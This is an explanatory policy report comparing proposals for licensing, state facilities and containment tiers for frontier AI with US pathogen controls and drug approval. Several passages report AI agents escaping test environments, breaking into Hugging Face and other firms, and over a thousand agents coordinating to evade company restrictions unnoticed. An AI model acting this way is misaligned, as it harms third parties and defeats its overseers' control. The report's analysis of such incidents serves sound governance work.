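# Licensing, State Facilities and Containment Levels for Dangerous AI Development

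## The question, and where the law stands in December 2026

No US law requires a company to get approval before it trains a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. By contrast, a US laboratory must register with the federal government, which inspects the premises and vets the staff, before it can keep the bacterium that causes anthrax.

Several proposals would narrow this difference by borrowing methods used to control pathogens. A government could require a licence for dangerous AI development, confine the work to facilities it controls, or set containment requirements that rise with the danger. How far such measures are justified depends partly on how much harm the work could do, and the companies say the harm could be very great. Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that a leaked prospectus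 from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Prospectuses routinely list even remote risks, so the warning is not an estimate of probability, but few industries describe their own products in such terms.

### How a frontier model is made, and where harm could arise

A developer starts with data, mostly trillions of words of text and computer code, and many thousands of specialised chips wired together in data centres. The model starts as a very long list of random numbers, called its weights. During training, the computers feed the model a passage, compare its prediction of the next fragment of text with the real one, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this for weeks or months. The total number of arithmetic operations is called the training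 compute, and legislators use it to estimate roughly, in advance, what a model will be able to do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and California's frontier AI law applies above 10^26.

The developer then trains the model further on problems whose answers a computer can check and on examples of the desired behaviour. This stage turns a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent, which is a model that carries out long tasks on its own, such as running programs, searching the web and sending messages. Next, the developer tests the model. Some of these tests are capability evaluations, which measure whether the model can do something dangerous, such as help build a weapon or break into computers. Finally, the developer releases the model, either by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling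 access, or by publishing them as an open-weight model that anyone may download. In practice the stages overlap, since developers test models during training and often use a new model inside the company before releasing it to the public.

Theft becomes possible as soon as the weights exist. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief with enough computers could run the model and, with some further training, remove its built-in safeguards. The developer might not notice the theft, because it would still have its own copy. A developer that chooses to release a model's weights openly creates a similar situation, because it cannot recall the file.

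Most misuse begins after a model is released, when a customer asks it for help with an attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards the developer chose and how it tested them. He makes the same argument about loss of control, where a model acts against its developers' intentions. Much of that risk, he argues, depends on how carefully they trained the model, how well they can see what goes on inside it, and whether they are willing or legally required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

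Developers can lose control of an AI model before they release it, as happened in 2026. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond the test environment. The best known is the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These security breaches were nowhere near a catastrophe, but they matter for the law because they happened during development, which a rule about release does not cover.

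What a control can do therefore depends largely on when it applies. A check just before release can catch weak safeguards against misuse, but by then someone may have stolen the weights, and the model may already have misbehaved in testing. A check before training could address all of these dangers, but an official would have to judge a model that does not yet exist.

### Three forms of control

*Licensing* forbids an activity unless a public authority has approved it beforehand, and the authority can withdraw its approval. An American utility, for example, may not run a nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The licensee stays a private company and works on its own premises. An AI licence could cover a company, a data centre, a single training run or the release of a single model, and the burden would differ greatly between these. Licensing each company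 would require a handful of decisions, while licensing each training run could require one every few weeks, depending on which runs needed a licence.

A *state-controlled facility* is a site that a government owns or runs, or where it controls access and directs the work, and the activity is forbidden outside such sites. The last known stocks of smallpox virus are held in two such facilities, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia. Because the definition requires this ban, it excludes a government laboratory that trains models while private companies do the same elsewhere. Even a privately owned data centre could qualify if the state decided who entered and what they worked on.

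*Tiered containment* sets levels of safety and security requirements, with stricter levels for more dangerous work. Biology has four biosafety levels, from BSL-1 for harmless microbes to BSL-4 for the deadliest. An AI version might let a developer train a weak model on ordinary servers, but require an isolated network, vetted staff and guarded weights for a model that evaluations had shown to be good at attacking computers. Companies have already adopted something like this voluntarily. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with policies for evaluating their models for severe risks and addressing those risks through information security, deployment safeguards and accountability measures.

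A government can combine licensing, state facilities and containment levels. An anthrax laboratory must be registered, which is a form of licensing, and must meet the biosafety level for each kind of work it does. The two smallpox laboratories are state facilities that operate at the highest biosafety level. For AI, a government could build one secure data centre and admit only licensed companies, which would compete with one another there.

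Each form is also weaker alone than it looks. The companies' present policies set out a ladder of standards without a licence, so no authority can stop the work on the ground that a developer has missed or rewritten its own standard. With a licence but no ladder, an authority could refuse permission, but developers would have no standard to meet.

### What the law requires before training begins

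The main federal measure in the United States is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but postponed it for fear of slowing an industry in which the country leads China. The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped them (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). The final text also cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

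Under the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), security agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together. Every step on the developer's side is voluntary. The designation depends only on cyber ability, so a model with exceptional ability in biology but none in hacking would fall outside it.

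Under the order's explicit terms, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. The law firm WilmerHale concludes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that, in practice, there is no compulsory safety test or government veto, and developers keep control of their launch dates. The order imposes no requirements before training begins.

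That clause governs only how officials may read one section of one order. It does not bind Congress, where a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would make federal review mandatory, and it does not cancel powers that the government holds under other laws. In the same month, the administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access, a step that the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls unprecedented. Outsiders cannot easily check how voluntary the new procedure is in practice, because the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it private. Smaller developers objected, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

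In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, announced agreements that let it evaluate models before public release and study them afterwards, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Like the order, these agreements depend on the companies' consent. Some states have binding laws. California's Senate Bill 53, the subject of Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to seek approval.

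The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came on 29 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins and after several company leaders had called for a slower pace. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The document, whose text Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length, bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes four layers of control:

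1. The company monitors the abilities and alignment of its models "during training and deployment", with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

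The first layer applies earlier in development than the June order because it covers training as well as release. Companies still don't have to meet any condition before starting a training run, and the reports go to the company's own board. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing them, and reported Trump's remark that outsiders would find it "very hard" to get into such complex models. The signatories accepted that laws might eventually codify the measures. Amodei and the president's adviser David Sacks immediately disagreed about how soon that should happen. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks, as Basu reported, treated the work as finished.

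European law goes further. Under the AI Act, the developer of a model in the most advanced class must assess and reduce its systemic risks, and must notify the European Commission once it knows that it is developing such a model. A developer who has planned a large training run will often know this before the run ends, so it can give notice during training. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says that few public authorities have claimed as much power over frontier AI. But the Act does not require a licence to train a model,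 so a developer who has notified the Commission need not wait for an answer.

It is also unclear how far the Act covers development. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the first test of its enforcement, which concerns pre-release incidents in which agents hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies in early December and that formal investigations could open that month. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If the exemption covers these incidents, the strictest Western regime has little control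 over the stage at which they occurred.

Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and file details with the regulator before they offer the public generative AI services that could sway opinion. These rules do not apply to developers who do not serve the public. WilmerHale considers the Chinese regime, like the European one, markedly more prescriptive than the June order. The Chinese government is also working on further AI legislation and safety standards, which could extend to training, but these plans do not themselves require developers to seek approval for it.

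### The points in dispute

A laboratory must get permission before working with anthrax, but neither US federal measures nor EU law requires AI developers to get permission first. Whether they should need it depends on four disputed questions.

Can anyone identify dangerous AI work before it is done? Officials can list pathogens by name, but a developer often learns what a model can do only by building and testing it. Can a facility contain an AI system when a thief can copy the weights and agents have already escaped test environments? Can other countries rebuild what one country restricts, so that the careful country loses its lead and the danger is only briefly delayed? Are governments fit for the task? A licensing office could lack expertise or come to serve the largest firms, and a state that ran the only permitted facility would hold whatever power the models inside it conferred.

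## How governments restrict research on dangerous pathogens

American controls on dangerous pathogens have two parts, which developed separately. Biosafety levels specify how to contain a microbe in a laboratory. Microbiologists devised them largely to avoid infecting themselves. The select agent rules govern who may have the microbe, and Congress wrote them with terrorists in mind.

### The four biosafety levels

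The levels come from a handbook that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, has published with the National Institutes of Health (NIH) since 1984. The current version is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. Each level adds requirements to those of the level below. The table draws mainly on *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) by ABSA International, a professional association for biosafety.

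| Level | Microbes | Practice it adds | Equipment it adds | Building features it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood microbes that do not consistently make healthy adults ill | Hand-washing, no food or drink, care with needles, disinfection of surfaces and waste, a safety manual | Gloves | A sink, doors, adequate lighting |
| BSL-2 | Causes of human disease that pose a moderate risk | Limited entry, an occupational health programme | A biosafety cabinet for any step that could splash or make a fine spray | A steam steriliser within reach |
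| BSL-3 | Microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when someone inhales them | Controlled entry; live material leaves only inside two containers | A cabinet for all work with live microbes; solid-front gowns or coveralls; breathing protection where needed | Two self-closing doors in a row, a hands-free sink, inward airflow, yearly tests of the facility |
| BSL-4 | Often fatal microbes that spread through the air and have no vaccine or treatment | A change of clothes on entry, a shower on exit, daily checks of containment and life support | Full-body suits with their own air supply | Airlocks, a sealed inner shell, separate ventilation, a steriliser that opens on both sides of the wall |

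A biosafety cabinet is a ventilated workbench with an opening at the front for the scientist's hands. Air flows inwards past the hands and leaves through filters fine enough to trap microbes, so the spray from a dropped tube stays inside. At BSL-3 the whole room works on the same principle. Fans remove more air than they supply, so air flows in from the corridor when someone opens a door. At BSL-4 a hose keeps the scientist's suit inflated, so if the suit tears, clean air blows out through the hole and keeps the virus out. Some BSL-4 laboratories use sealed cabinets with built-in gloves instead of suits.

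Construction requirements change most between BSL-2 and BSL-3, where infection through the air becomes a serious danger. A fairly ordinary room can serve as a BSL-2 laboratory if it has a suitable bench and the staff follow good practices, but a BSL-3 laboratory needs special ventilation and a separate entrance.

The right biosafety level depends on the work as well as the microbe. A hospital laboratory may test a patient's sample for anthrax at BSL-2, but a team that grows the bacterium in quantity, or does anything likely to make it airborne, should work at BSL-3. BMBL gives summaries for particular microbes but also calls for each laboratory to assess the risk of its own procedures.

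The foreword to BMBL, the CDC handbook, describes it as advisory but recognises that some people use it as a regulation. Other rules make it binding. Under eCFR's *§ 73.12 Biosafety*, part of the federal regulations on select agents, a registered laboratory must write a biosafety plan that matches the risk of the agent and its intended use, and its containment must be sufficient to hold the agent. In preparing the plan, the laboratory "should consider" BMBL. That wording leaves a little room for other methods, but *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of these rules for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that federal inspectors use checklists based on BMBL and can penalise laboratories that fall short. NIH also attaches its own containment guidelines for genetically engineered organisms to its research funding. Because the obligation is in a short regulation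 and the technical detail is in separate guidance, scientists can revise the detail without waiting for Congress.

### One laboratory under the select agent rules

Congress was slow to restrict possession of dangerous pathogens. In 1995 an Ohio man bought plague bacteria by mail order, and a law passed the next year led to federal controls on shipping listed pathogens. But a laboratory that already had one could keep it without telling the government. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. Congress then barred certain people from having listed pathogens and required laboratories that held them to register. The listed pathogens and toxins are called select agents. The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP), run jointly by the CDC and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), has enforced these rules since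 2003.

Suppose an immunologist at a public university wants to test whether a new antibody protects mice against anthrax. The university must first apply for registration, naming the agent, the rooms, the people who will have access and the work they will do. Anthrax threatens livestock as well as people, so the university may choose either agency as its regulator. It also appoints a responsible official, an employee who must make sure that the laboratory complies.

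The FBI checks everyone who will have access to the pathogens. It searches electronic records for disqualifications listed by Congress, such as a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, illegal drug use or unlawful presence in the country. The search does not assess competence. Clearance lasts three years, and 8,902 people held it at the end of 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's latest annual report. That year, the FBI identified 18 people whom the law barred from access. Four appealed unsuccessfully.

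Meanwhile the university writes three plans. The security plan covers theft, loss and unauthorised entry, and the incident response plan covers what staff should do if something goes wrong. The biosafety plan must describe the hazards of the agent and the laboratory's procedures, along with the equipment and building features that protect against them. It must also give a validated method for disinfecting or destroying everything the agent may have contaminated, including animal bedding and carcasses. Staff must test the biosafety plan in a drill at least once a year and record any problems they find. Because anthrax is a "Tier 1" agent, among those with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, the university must also enrol everyone with access to it in an occupational health programme.

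Before the bacterium arrives, inspectors examine the rooms, read the documents and interview the staff. The government issues a certificate only when the university has met every requirement. The process can take years. One of the seven new registrations that FSAP approved in 2024 came from a 2019 application. Even with a certificate, the university needs separate approval before another laboratory can send it the bacterium.

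The certificate covers specific agents, rooms and work. If the immunologist wants to use another room, study plague as well or change the aim of the project, the university must apply for an amendment, and a significant change can lead to another inspection. In 2024, FSAP approved 960 amendments that required its review, about four for each of the 230 registered institutions. Of these, 551 modified the description of the work or its attachments.

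Some experiments need special permission even in a registered laboratory. For example, an immunologist might propose to breed antibiotic-resistant anthrax to test whether an antibody works when antibiotics fail. This is a "restricted experiment" if the bacterium is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control. The same category covers engineering the genes for the most lethal toxins, and combining the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak with the one that causes COVID-19 in ways that transfer genes for virulence. A laboratory also needs approval to keep what such an experiment produces.

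Inspectors return every three years to decide whether to renew the registration. They also visit at least once in between, often unannounced, and after serious incidents. The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) carried out 196 inspections in 2024. It aims to send its findings within 30 business days, and in 2025 it issued 164 final reports after an average of 19 business days, with 88 percent on time (FSAP figures). FSAP's *Publication of the 2025 FSAP Inspection Report Processing Annual Summary* attributes all but one of the 20 late reports to limited operations between 1 October and 12 November, during the federal government shutdown.

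Between inspections, the university keeps an inventory of its vials and must report any theft, loss or release immediately. Releases include needle-sticks, bites from infected mice and spills outside the cabinet, even if the pathogen never leaves the laboratory.

If inspectors find systemic faults, the university must correct them within 30 days or agree to a corrective action plan with deadlines and progress reports. The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) can suspend a registration when a violation endangers health or safety, and can revoke it for the most serious or repeated failures. FSAP's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* allows a suspension to be limited to one agent, one investigator's work or one area, so a fault in the mouse room need not stop work elsewhere. Work under the suspended part of the registration must stop immediately. The government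 can also seek fines, and it refers possible crimes to the FBI.

All these duties apply to possession and research, even before the university has a treatment to sell. A rule that covered only the finished treatment would come too late, because anthrax can infect a worker or be stolen on the day it arrives. A senior official at a high-containment laboratory told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that with cars or financial products the danger comes from the product, whereas with pathogen research it comes from an ingredient. AI development fits neither description exactly, since anything dangerous would be created during the work.

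### What the enforcement figures show

From 2003 to 2016, FSAP suspended or revoked 10 registrations for serious violations, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Anderson-Samways and Acharya, who cite this figure, think it is reasonably high, given that only about 300 institutions had registrations in 2016. But if the number of institutions was about 300 throughout, FSAP suspended or revoked only roughly one registration in 400 each year.

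FSAP has been much more willing to refuse restricted experiments. From 2014 to 2021, the CDC's part of the programme received 113 requests, according to Anderson-Samways and Acharya. It found that 20 met the definition and denied eight of those because the experiments could have compromised the control of disease in humans. The work is rare, involving only nine institutions, about 3 percent of those registered. In 2024, FSAP received two requests that met the definition, both for engineered versions of botulinum toxin, and approved both.

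It did not suspend or revoke any registrations that year. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. One lost item was later found, and the other eight losses were record-keeping errors, such as a vial that someone had used or destroyed without updating the inventory. There were 273 reports of releases, of which 231 involved someone being exposed at work, but nobody fell ill. Institutions outside the registration scheme filed 190 of the reports. A hospital laboratory, for example, may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learn only later what was in it.

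The list of select agents changes over time. The Federal Select Agent Program's *HHS and USDA Select Agents and Toxins* (2025) has 63 entries, 15 of them in Tier 1. The program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) had announced the removal of five agents, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that people usually catch from livestock or unpasteurised milk. APHIS (2024) explained that removing regulatory barriers would help research on vaccines and diagnostics. The three *Brucella* species were the agents laboratories most often registered with the CDC in 2024, and they accounted for 240 of the 1,391 reports the CDC received that year of select agents found in samples. Some of the program's counts should therefore fall from 2025 even if laboratories become no safer.

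It is impossible to tell from these figures how many accidents the rules have prevented. A laboratory that lost its registration might never have had an accident, and the statistics don't include accidents that laboratories avoided by being careful for fear of inspectors. A year without suspensions could mean that laboratories complied or that inspectors were lenient. There is also no good comparison group, since the rules took effect across the whole country and no equivalent national figures exist for the years before. Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that FSAP has probably made the country safer, partly because there were no national regulations before it. In fact, an earlier rule covered shipments, though none covered possession. They also interviewed three former CDC officials, who all considered registration effective. These officials know the programme well, but they may be inclined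 to favour it because they worked on it. The eight refused experiments are better evidence, because in each case the government stopped something a laboratory wanted to do, although no one can know whether the experiment would have caused harm.

FSAP itself claims that since 2003 work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no reported illness among the public. This does not rule out infections that workers survived. The record makes frequent public outbreaks unlikely, but it is weak evidence about an accident that might happen once in a century and kill millions. Even if these laboratories caused a public outbreak once a decade on average, at random, the chance of having none in the 22 years from 2003 to 2024 would be about 11 percent.

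Select agents have turned up at least 100 times since 2003 in facilities without the necessary registration, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a trade summary of a September 2026 government notice. Inspectors had no reason to visit these facilities, and the number of undiscovered cases is unknown.

### Canada's licence and pathogens on no list

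FSAP regulates pathogens by name, so an unlisted animal virus that a scientist altered to spread easily between people could be more dangerous than most of the 63 entries and still fall outside the rules. The United States has had separate policies on gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties), but when Anderson-Samways and Acharya wrote, these applied only to institutions with federal funding.

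Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act sorts microbes into risk groups according to the danger they pose to an infected person and to the public. A laboratory generally needs a licence for anything in Risk Group 2 or above, which includes common causes of food poisoning as well as Ebola. The law also lists specific microbes, but an unlisted one still counts if it meets the definition of one of these groups. A dangerous altered animal virus would therefore need a licence even if no official had heard of it.

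To get a research licence in Canada, an institution must assess the risks and plan how it will control them, from the design of a project through the experiments to the use and publication of the results. The country has stricter rules for a list of especially dangerous agents, including anthrax, with specific requirements much like the American ones. A laboratory working with a new agent must assess the danger itself and satisfy the regulator.

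Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider Canada's system better than FSAP at handling uncertain and extreme risks, though probably far from perfect. They base this on the system's design and give no figures on Canadian accidents or licence refusals. They seem right about the design, because a licence requirement based on risk can cover a new pathogen before an official adds it to a list. But the system works only as well as its risk assessments, and experts can disagree widely about the risk from a pathogen that nobody has made yet.

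### Smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease

Many institutions still have dangerous pathogens under registration rules. In 2024, 119 institutions were registered for Tier 1 agents. Governments have restricted a few viruses further by confining them to particular sites.

When the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, the virus survived only in laboratories. Dozens of laboratories had held it in the 1970s, and in 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after working above one of them. The WHO urged governments to destroy their stocks or hand them over. By the mid-1980s only two authorised collections remained, one at the CDC in Atlanta and the other in Moscow. Russia later moved the Moscow collection to Vector, a state laboratory in Siberia. A WHO committee reviews proposals for research with the live virus, and WHO teams inspect both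 sites. Member states have repeatedly put off deciding when to destroy the remaining stocks.

The WHO cannot enforce its restrictions on holding smallpox virus, so they depend on governments' consent. Under US criminal law, anyone who knowingly possesses the virus without the health secretary's authority faces at least 25 years in prison. Even so, in 2014 government scientists clearing out a cold room in Bethesda, Maryland, found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, two of which still contained live virus.

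Foot-and-mouth disease rarely infects people, but it spreads quickly among cattle, pigs and sheep, and other countries stop buying meat from a country that has it. The United States has not had an outbreak since 1929. A 1948 law barred the live virus from the US mainland and allowed research only on a coastal island separated from the mainland by water deep enough for ships and not connected to it by a tunnel. The government chose Plum Island, off Long Island in New York, and has studied the virus there since the 1950s.

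Congress has since relaxed the rule. The agriculture secretary may now permit research on the mainland if it is necessary and in the public interest, and in 2008 Congress directed the secretary to issue a permit for the laboratory that would replace Plum Island. The government built it in Manhattan, Kansas, in cattle country, where containment depends on engineering rather than surrounding water. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council calculated from the government's assessment that the virus had a nearly 70 percent chance of escaping and causing an infection over the laboratory's 50-year life. After changes to the design, the government put the chance at about 0.1 percent, which the council's reviewers thought was far too optimistic.

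Governments could confine work on the smallpox and foot-and-mouth viruses to so few sites mostly because hardly anyone else needed them. No doctor has smallpox patients to diagnose, and manufacturers make the vaccine from a different and much milder virus. American vets do not normally see foot-and-mouth disease either. By contrast, the bacterium that causes tularaemia, a Tier 1 agent, lives in rabbits and ticks. In 2024 US laboratories reported finding it in samples 214 times, 145 of them from people. No government could confine it to two sites, because it would keep turning up in hospitals. The foot-and-mouth rule also applies only within the United States. The disease is common in parts of Africa and Asia, and laboratories in other countries still work with the virus, but the law can keep it away from American herds without any foreign government's agreement.

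Smallpox was also easier to restrict because the virus no longer existed outside laboratories, so those that gave up their stocks could not collect it again from patients. That advantage has weakened. Scientists have published the smallpox genome, and in 2017 news emerged that a Canadian team had assembled horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Keeping smallpox in only two places now depends partly on whether companies that make DNA to order check what their customers request.

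Confinement caused little disruption in both cases because the research was mostly public already and no large industry depended on growing either virus. A law that allowed frontier AI development at only one or two sites would meet far more resistance, since it would take away the main activity of some of the world's most valuable companies.

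## The case for licensing AI development

Most laws let people act and punish them afterwards if they cause harm. Supporters of licensing argue that companies should instead need permission before they begin the most dangerous AI development. They say that some of the damage could happen before a model is released and might be irreversible, and that the threat of a penalty would be too weak to prevent it.

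The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only up to the amount it could pay. Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion plans a training run with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $5 billion, and if it cared only about money it would spend no more than that on removing the risk. Fines are limited in the same way. Prison sentences aren't, but they do little to deter an executive who believes that nothing will go wrong. And when several companies could do the same dangerous work, it takes only one that thinks the work is safe to expose everyone to the risk.

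Shavell also saw an advantage in lawsuits, because companies usually know more about their risks than officials do, and the threat of a lawsuit leaves the choice of precautions to them. AI developers know more about their models than any government does. Supporters of licensing reply that a licence makes developers disclose this knowledge, because an official can withhold permission until the applicant produces the evidence.

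### A licence to deploy and a licence to develop

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the standard early statement of the case. It is a white paper whose contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It argues that a model can have dangerous abilities nobody predicted, that users get around the safeguards on a released model, and that models spread quickly. In February 2023, for example, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model. Within a week, people had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms.

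Anderljung and colleagues distinguish two licences. A developer would need a deployment licence to release a frontier model widely, and would get it by showing that the model met specified safety standards. A development licence would apply earlier. To get one, a developer might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess risks before each new training run.

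They give several reasons why a deployment licence might not be enough. Someone can steal a model before its release. Companies also use new models internally and let contractors test them, so "deployment" has no clear starting point. Some models may never go on sale, because the company would rather use them to invent things and sell the inventions.

Their proposal has a limit that both sides often overlook. It would license only the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. In 2023 they thought that licensing existing models could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk.

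The evidence of possible large-scale harm is much stronger now. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI worked out how to reach the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. It is harder to say whether other kinds of regulation are inadequate, because governments have hardly tried them. The European Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August.

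The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their models outran their safeguards, and complains that none had taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. That complaint is now partly out of date. OpenAI has disclosed that it paused training of its most capable models in September, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), and Anthropic has put off its next large training run by at least six weeks. But these pauses are voluntary, so each company can decide when to resume. Parekh notes in a companion post that Amodei calls Anthropic's recent steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

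### The example of drug approval

Approval regulation means licensing a product on the basis of required experiments. The usual model is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States.

Its most famous success was keeping thalidomide off the American market. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative, already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety data poor and kept asking for more. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to missing and shortened limbs in newborn babies. About 10,000 babies worldwide were eventually affected. The United States largely escaped, but the company had already supplied tablets to some 20,000 Americans through their doctors, in what it called trials. It could do this because the law then controlled drug testing much more loosely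 than drug sales. Seventeen American children were born with the injuries, some after their mothers took tablets from abroad. Congress tightened the law in 1962, and companies now have to submit their plans to the FDA before they test a new drug on people.

The FDA's veto on sales worked, but much of the American harm came from the development stage, which an AI licence limited to deployment would not cover. However, one famous success does not show that approval regulation does more good than harm, since the FDA's caution also delays good medicines.

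The FDA now uses different defaults for drug trials and drug sales. A company that files a plan for human trials may start after 30 days unless the agency orders it to wait, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. An AI law could use either default.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts this approach to AI. Only the largest projects would be covered. They would need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, and would then be monitored. Salvador concedes that the scheme would be difficult to run. For instance, a company might deploy a model without permission, and regulators have no settled standard of readiness and no fully reliable experiments for judging it.

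In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. A drug is a fixed molecule, but companies and customers can keep modifying a model, so it is hard to say what product a regulator would be approving. Drug trials measure harm in a sample of patients, while nobody can yet list the harms a frontier model might cause, let alone estimate how likely they are. Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval for AI altogether. They expect that better tests and experience with milder rules could make it more workable, which suggests starting with those rules if there is time.

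### One training run under a licence

No Western country licenses training runs, so the example below combines features of proposals by Anderljung and colleagues, Salvador, and Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation who wrote *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024). Suppose a company wants to train a successor to its best model in a rented data centre.

The company must apply for a license because its training run will use more compute than a threshold in the law. The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) has no counterpart to this trigger, since a university that wants anthrax knows that anthrax is on the program's list.

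*Application.* The company names the data centre, the people who will have access to the weights, and the purpose and size of the run. This closely copies an application to FSAP, except that the site may belong to someone else. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need another to train a model there.

*Security and risk plans.* The security plan also follows FSAP. It covers access to the model, protection against disloyal employees, and hardware that prevents the weights from being copied. The risk plan only loosely resembles a laboratory's biosafety plan, which describes a known microbe. The AI company must predict what its new model will be able to do, using earlier models and small trial runs. The company should also state which test results would make it stop.

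An AI company would need the regulator's permission before it started training, just as laboratories must register under FSAP before they start work. Some laboratories have waited years for registration. An AI company would have thousands of expensive chips reserved for the training run while it waited, so the law would need a deadline for decisions.

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. The licence could require tests on these copies, as Smith proposes. A half-trained model does not follow instructions well, so testers would first have to give the copy some extra training to find out what it could do. If it was much better at hacking than the company had predicted, training would stop until the company had stronger security. The nearest equivalent in FSAP is the special permission for restricted experiments, but a laboratory gets that before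 the experiment begins.

*Permission to use and release.* After training, the regulator reviews the results and decides whether the company's own staff may use the model, and later whether customers may. FSAP does not license sales, so the precedent for this step is drug approval. The regulator could attach conditions, such as a gradual release, monitoring for misuse, or new tests if users find ways to make the model more capable.

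*Inspection.* The Federal Select Agent Program inspects a laboratory at least twice in each three-year registration period. An AI company can build several generations of models in that time, so an AI regulator would probably need inspectors based permanently at the company, as bank examiners are at banks.

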